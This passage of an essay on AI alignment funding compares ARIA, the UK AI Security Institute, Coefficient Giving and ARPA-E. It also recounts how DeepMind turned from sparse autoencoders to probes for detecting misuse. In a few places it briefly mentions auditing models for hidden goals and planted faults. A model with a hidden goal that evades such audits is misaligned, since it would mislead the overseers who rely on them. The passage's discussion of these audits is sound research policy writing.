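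ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a £20 million call for this work, issued in May 2026. Its schedule is much faster than ARPA-E's. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and each spends the first six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it has certain security properties. A separate team, which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break the software. In the last week, the builders study the attacks and agree a new target with ARIA. ARIA has since chosen eight projects.

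Under this arrangement, no target is more than two months old. A team that picks a new target every two months could drift towards whatever is easiest to prove, but ARIA has to approve each one, and the attackers have no reason to go easy on the team. DARPA used a similar test in its HACMS program. Attackers tried to break into vehicles running formally verified software, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

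Secure software is a fairly different goal from alignment, however. Safeguarded AI followed its best opportunity and ended up serving a somewhat different purpose, as the ARPA-E battery company 24M did when it moved from cars to the power grid. ARIA may well have been right to do this, but it may be wrong to count all of the £59 million as alignment funding.

### Panels at the AI Security Institute

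The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A total of £27 million was available, or about £450,000 per funded project.

Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project first described their problem and approach in up to 500 words. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging these outlines: relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned to help. A panel that didn't include the sponsor assessed the revised proposal.

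At ARPA-E, the program director who negotiates a project's terms has usually also recommended it. AISI separates the two jobs, so a sponsor who becomes attached to a proposal can't vote for it. But sponsors became involved only after shortlisting, when AISI had already rejected seven out of eight applicants. Its timetable allowed one week for shortlisting, and unusual ideas that take time to understand were probably the most likely to be rejected then.

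AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they submit a report on their milestones. Some grantees also continue to get advice from AISI researchers. AISI's guidance doesn't mention go/no-go milestones, so a missed target may lead only to a conversation.

UK AISI expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, *The Alignment Project* page said a similar program was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. An economist or physicist who had moved into alignment for the first round would have had little warning of the change.

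### Individual grantmakers at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has much more money. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

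Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate in 2018. The grant process took six weeks. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Those conditions control how fast Resolution grows but don't test whether its research is working.

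The grantmakers also shape what people apply for, which a panel that only scores the requests it receives cannot do. Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient's technical team, gives an example in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025). Jason Gross, a researcher, asked for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged a bigger plan, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and then to Theorem, a software verification company. Gross and a co-founder say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high otherwise.

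Mendel's team had three grant investigators in 2025 and expected to award more than $140 million, or about $47 million each. An ARPA-E program director handled roughly $18 million a year and had contractors to help track the projects. At ARPA-E's ratio, Coefficient would need about 55 program directors for the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026. Large grants to established organisations need less attention per dollar, but Coefficient reports that staff time is its main constraint. It could adopt ARPA-E's selection methods immediately, but would need years of hiring before it could copy the quarterly reviews.

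### Why averaging suits alignment badly

Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches could work at all, so an average score may mostly record how many reviewers belong to each camp.

Suppose 80 percent of reviewers favor experiments on current models and 20 percent favor mathematical theory. Reviewers give a good proposal a 5 if it comes from their own camp and a 2 if it comes from the other. Three randomly chosen reviewers score each proposal, which needs an average of 4.5 to be funded. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 average only 4, so all three reviewers must come from the proposal's own camp. That happens 51 percent of the time (0.8³) for an experimental proposal and 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³) for a theoretical one. A good experimental proposal is therefore 64 times as likely to be funded, although its camp has only four times as many reviewers.

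Real reviewers are less tribal than those in the example, and real cutoffs are often lower. But the example shows that averaging can nearly eliminate a minority approach even when its best proposals are just as good.

ARIA's rules go further than ARPA-E's to prevent this. Reviewers use their judgement to give each proposal an overall score, rather than adding or averaging its marks for each criterion. ARIA tells its staff to expect proposals to "spike", meaning to be very strong in some respects and weak in others. No reviewer can advance or reject an applicant. The program director must present and defend a proposed set of projects at an internal meeting, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

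This protects an unusual idea only if the program director likes it. A director who shares the majority view could be harsher than the panel, and nobody would outvote them. Wang's study of rejected papers in machine learning, a field close to alignment, is another reason not to rely on one person's enthusiasm. Even if ARPA-E's program directors did no harm by overriding the scores, a director choosing among theories of AI goals might not do as well.

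### A small field with one dominant funder

If an ARPA-E program director rejects a good battery proposal, the applicant can seek funding elsewhere, including from companies and the rest of the Department of Energy. Alignment researchers outside the AI companies have fewer alternatives. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public list compiled partly from estimates, puts philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2025 at about $550 million. Coefficient provided roughly $400 million of this, or 72 percent. Its share is expected to fall to about 56 percent in 2026 because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation plan to give much more. The list leaves out government programs and the AI companies' own research, and it counts some money twice.

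The beliefs of a few grantmakers therefore matter a great deal. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that without him Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and theory, because nobody else on the team knew those areas as well. A branch of research can thus depend on whether one person takes a job. Another commenter complained that most of Coefficient's grantmakers don't understand the hardest parts of alignment. A grantmaker who disagreed with that commenter about which parts are hardest would fund different work.

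Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff are involved in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and notes that these ties also provide useful information. ARIA is stricter. A program director with a conflict can't see the proposal, and another director leads the evaluation. In a small field, though, people with no connection to an applicant may know the least about the work.

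Some of the money also comes from the companies whose models the researchers study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. AISI's guidance lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle mark down research that might embarrass it, though there is no evidence that any has. Anthropic's staff are expected to give away billions, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as one of two main vehicles for such new donations. TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

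Several program directors with separate budgets would help with most of these problems. If three directors decided independently, and each had a 30 percent chance of backing an unusual idea, the chance that at least one would back it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If they had trained in the same place and read the same essays, they would tend to make the same decisions, and the chance would stay close to 30 percent. A funder that wants this benefit has to hire directors who disagree and let them fund projects without reaching a consensus.

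Small outside funders can play the same role. Manifund, an online platform, gives individual researchers a budget to award as they like. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* reports that in August 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund picked this example while raising money, so it is weak evidence of how the average grant turned out. But it shows how a group can start without first persuading the largest funder.

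A large funder could also let an outside expert champion one rejected proposal a year. The expert would publish a signed explanation of what the reviewers missed, declare any ties to the applicant, and have no part in judging the results. The last condition matters because the expert and the applicant will probably know each other in this field.

The easiest improvement would be to publish the reasons for each award. ARIA already requires its program directors to justify their choices internally. A published paragraph on each award, with the main objection and the director's answer, would let researchers see whether the director had relied on one theory for all of them. Funders should be more careful about publishing reasons for rejections, because doing so could damage a young researcher's career.

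### How DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave an unusually frank account of its decision to lower the priority of sparse autoencoders, a method it had put much of its effort into.

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Many researchers thought that single numbers usually mixed several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is another network that learns to rewrite the list using a few entries from a much longer dictionary. In the version DeepMind used, training minimises:

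error in rebuilding the activations + λ × number of dictionary entries used

The constant λ sets how strongly to favor short descriptions over accurate ones. Researchers hoped each entry would match one concept, such as French text or a request for a weapon, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using.

An autoencoder can score well on this formula and still not be useful. The team therefore tested whether it helped detect harmful user requests, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. If the dictionary entries were the model's real concepts, a detector that used only a few of them should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training examples and so work better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

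The alternative method was a linear probe, which is much older and needs much less compute. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples.

The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped for an advantage. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder was evidently losing relevant information.

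*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data, and also found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. Two of DeepMind's researchers worked on that study as well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a group centered on Stanford, found that simpler methods were better at both detecting concepts and steering a model's behavior.

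DeepMind's team kept autoencoders as one tool among several and accepted that other groups might continue working on them, though it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

The main objection is that the test favored the probe. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it, so an auditor searching for an unknown fault can't train one. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Anthropic's blind audit partly supports them, because autoencoders helped auditors search for the model's hidden goal. A second objection is that the method was young. Retraining on chat data had made a large difference, so further improvements might have closed the rest of the gap.

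The team later generalized this change of approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), team lead Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for starting from a practical problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring progress on a proxy task. The same month, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large free collection of autoencoders and related tools, so other researchers could keep using the method.

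In January 2026 Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their research had helped Google deploy probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Simple probes that worked on short texts often failed on long ones until the team redesigned them. Still, the team had gone from a disappointing result to probes in daily use in under a year. Catching a malicious user is easier than catching a model with a hidden goal, and it is still unclear how much the decision helps with the harder problem.

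### What an outside funder could copy

DeepMind's researchers kept their salaries when they gave up on their method. A university group with a three-year grant to improve autoencoders would have risked its funding by publishing the same result. An outside funder that wants honest negative results should therefore promise to keep paying a team for a fixed period if the team abandons its plan for a good reason. The team would have, say, six weeks to propose something else.

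The funder could also require a comparison with a simpler method from the start. For autoencoders, the fairest test would address the main objection by using faults that the auditors don't know about. A milestone might read: "By month nine, auditors with autoencoders will find more planted faults than auditors with the same time and budget who have only ordinary tools." If the two groups did equally well, the program director would have a strong reason to redirect the project. As with the 20-model audit, both groups would need enough models to examine.

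A dominant funder should be slower than DeepMind to abandon a whole approach. When one company's team drops autoencoders, other teams can continue the work and prove that decision wrong. If a funder with most of the philanthropic money stopped supporting the work, there might be nobody left to continue it. The funder could reserve perhaps a tenth of its budget in an area for teams that disagree with its decision and can name a result that would show they were right.

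ARIA's changes of direction suggest that stopping is easier between stages than during one. It cancelled one competition before making the award and declined to start another phase, apparently without cutting short any running project. It has also planned for the harder decision of whether to stop a project partway through. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing for £14.2 million of tool-building awards describes projects of 27 to 30 months with a go/no-go decision after 12 months. An alignment funder could use shorter stages, so that more of its decisions are about whether to start something new.

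### Funding people or funding projects

DeepMind's history partly supports funding people, because the team was more valuable than its method. The study of Howard Hughes scientists also supports this, but those scientists had long records in an established field, and few alignment researchers do. A funder that backed only proven people would keep funding the same small group, with its existing friendships and shared assumptions.

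Project grants make it easier to fund people who are new to alignment, because a panel can judge a specific proposal more easily than a newcomer's general promise in the field. The Alignment Project funded Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who study rules and incentives, to work on how to control AI systems. It also funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

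The best choice depends mostly on how soon anyone can check the work:

| Kind of work | What to fund | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audits, test suites and verified software | A project with fixed milestones | Results that a separate team has checked |
| New experimental methods | A team that can change its plan | Comparison with a simple rival, and what the team dropped and why |
| Theory and conceptual research | A person or small group for several years | Whether the ideas produce testable predictions, or critics find them worth answering |
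| First work by newcomers | A small project | Whether they learned enough to justify longer support |

Coefficient's largest grants are closer to funding people. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. Resolution plans to look for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for ways to achieve it, so a discouraging result could count as success. It is therefore particularly important for the funder to agree in advance what a useful discouraging result would look like, because otherwise almost any outcome could justify the next grant.

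### Three-year terms in a field that changes within months

ARIA published the original plan for its Safeguarded AI program in early 2024 and had cancelled a central part of it by November 2025. Some ARPA-E program directors take 18 months to launch a program. A director who started when ARIA published its plan and took that long would have made the first awards at about the time the plan went out of date.

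Awards should still last longer than a few months, because good researchers won't leave secure jobs for an eight-week contract and theoretical work can take years. A funder can guarantee a team's salaries for two or three years while setting targets only for the next two to six months. ARIA's cybersecurity projects come close to this, with 10 to 15 months of funding and a new target every eight weeks.

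Fixed terms for program directors are harder to justify in alignment funding than at ARPA-E, because alignment funders struggle to hire suitable people. When Coefficient offered Mendel a job, it had no other candidate left for the post. With three investigators on three-year terms, Coefficient would lose one a year on average, along with that person's knowledge of the grantees. When Ammann took over from Dalrymple at ARIA, Ammann already knew the projects, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. A renewable term with a named deputy would keep some of the benefit of turnover with less risk.

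Funders also differ in who takes the blame for a failed project. At ARIA, the program director recommends projects and the chief executive approves them, so two identifiable people answer for public money. Dalrymple explained the cancelled competition publicly, under his own name. Panels and a coalition of funders make the Alignment Project's choices, so it is hard to hold any one person responsible. At Coefficient, two people approve a typical grant, and Coefficient named the grantmakers who recommended the Redwood and Epoch awards in its update to give them credit. If it also named the people behind failed grants, it would have to make clear that recommending a reasonable grant that failed wouldn't harm their careers, or they would start choosing safer ones.

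No legislature can hold a hearing on Coefficient's choices as the House did on ARPA-E's. Coefficient's donors can complain, but they lose only money if a project ends badly, while the researchers lose their jobs. For some alignment work, the public could be harmed most. A battery that fails its test goes back to the laboratory, but an auditing method that wrongly passes a dangerous model could lead a company to release it, probably after the grant had been recorded as a success.
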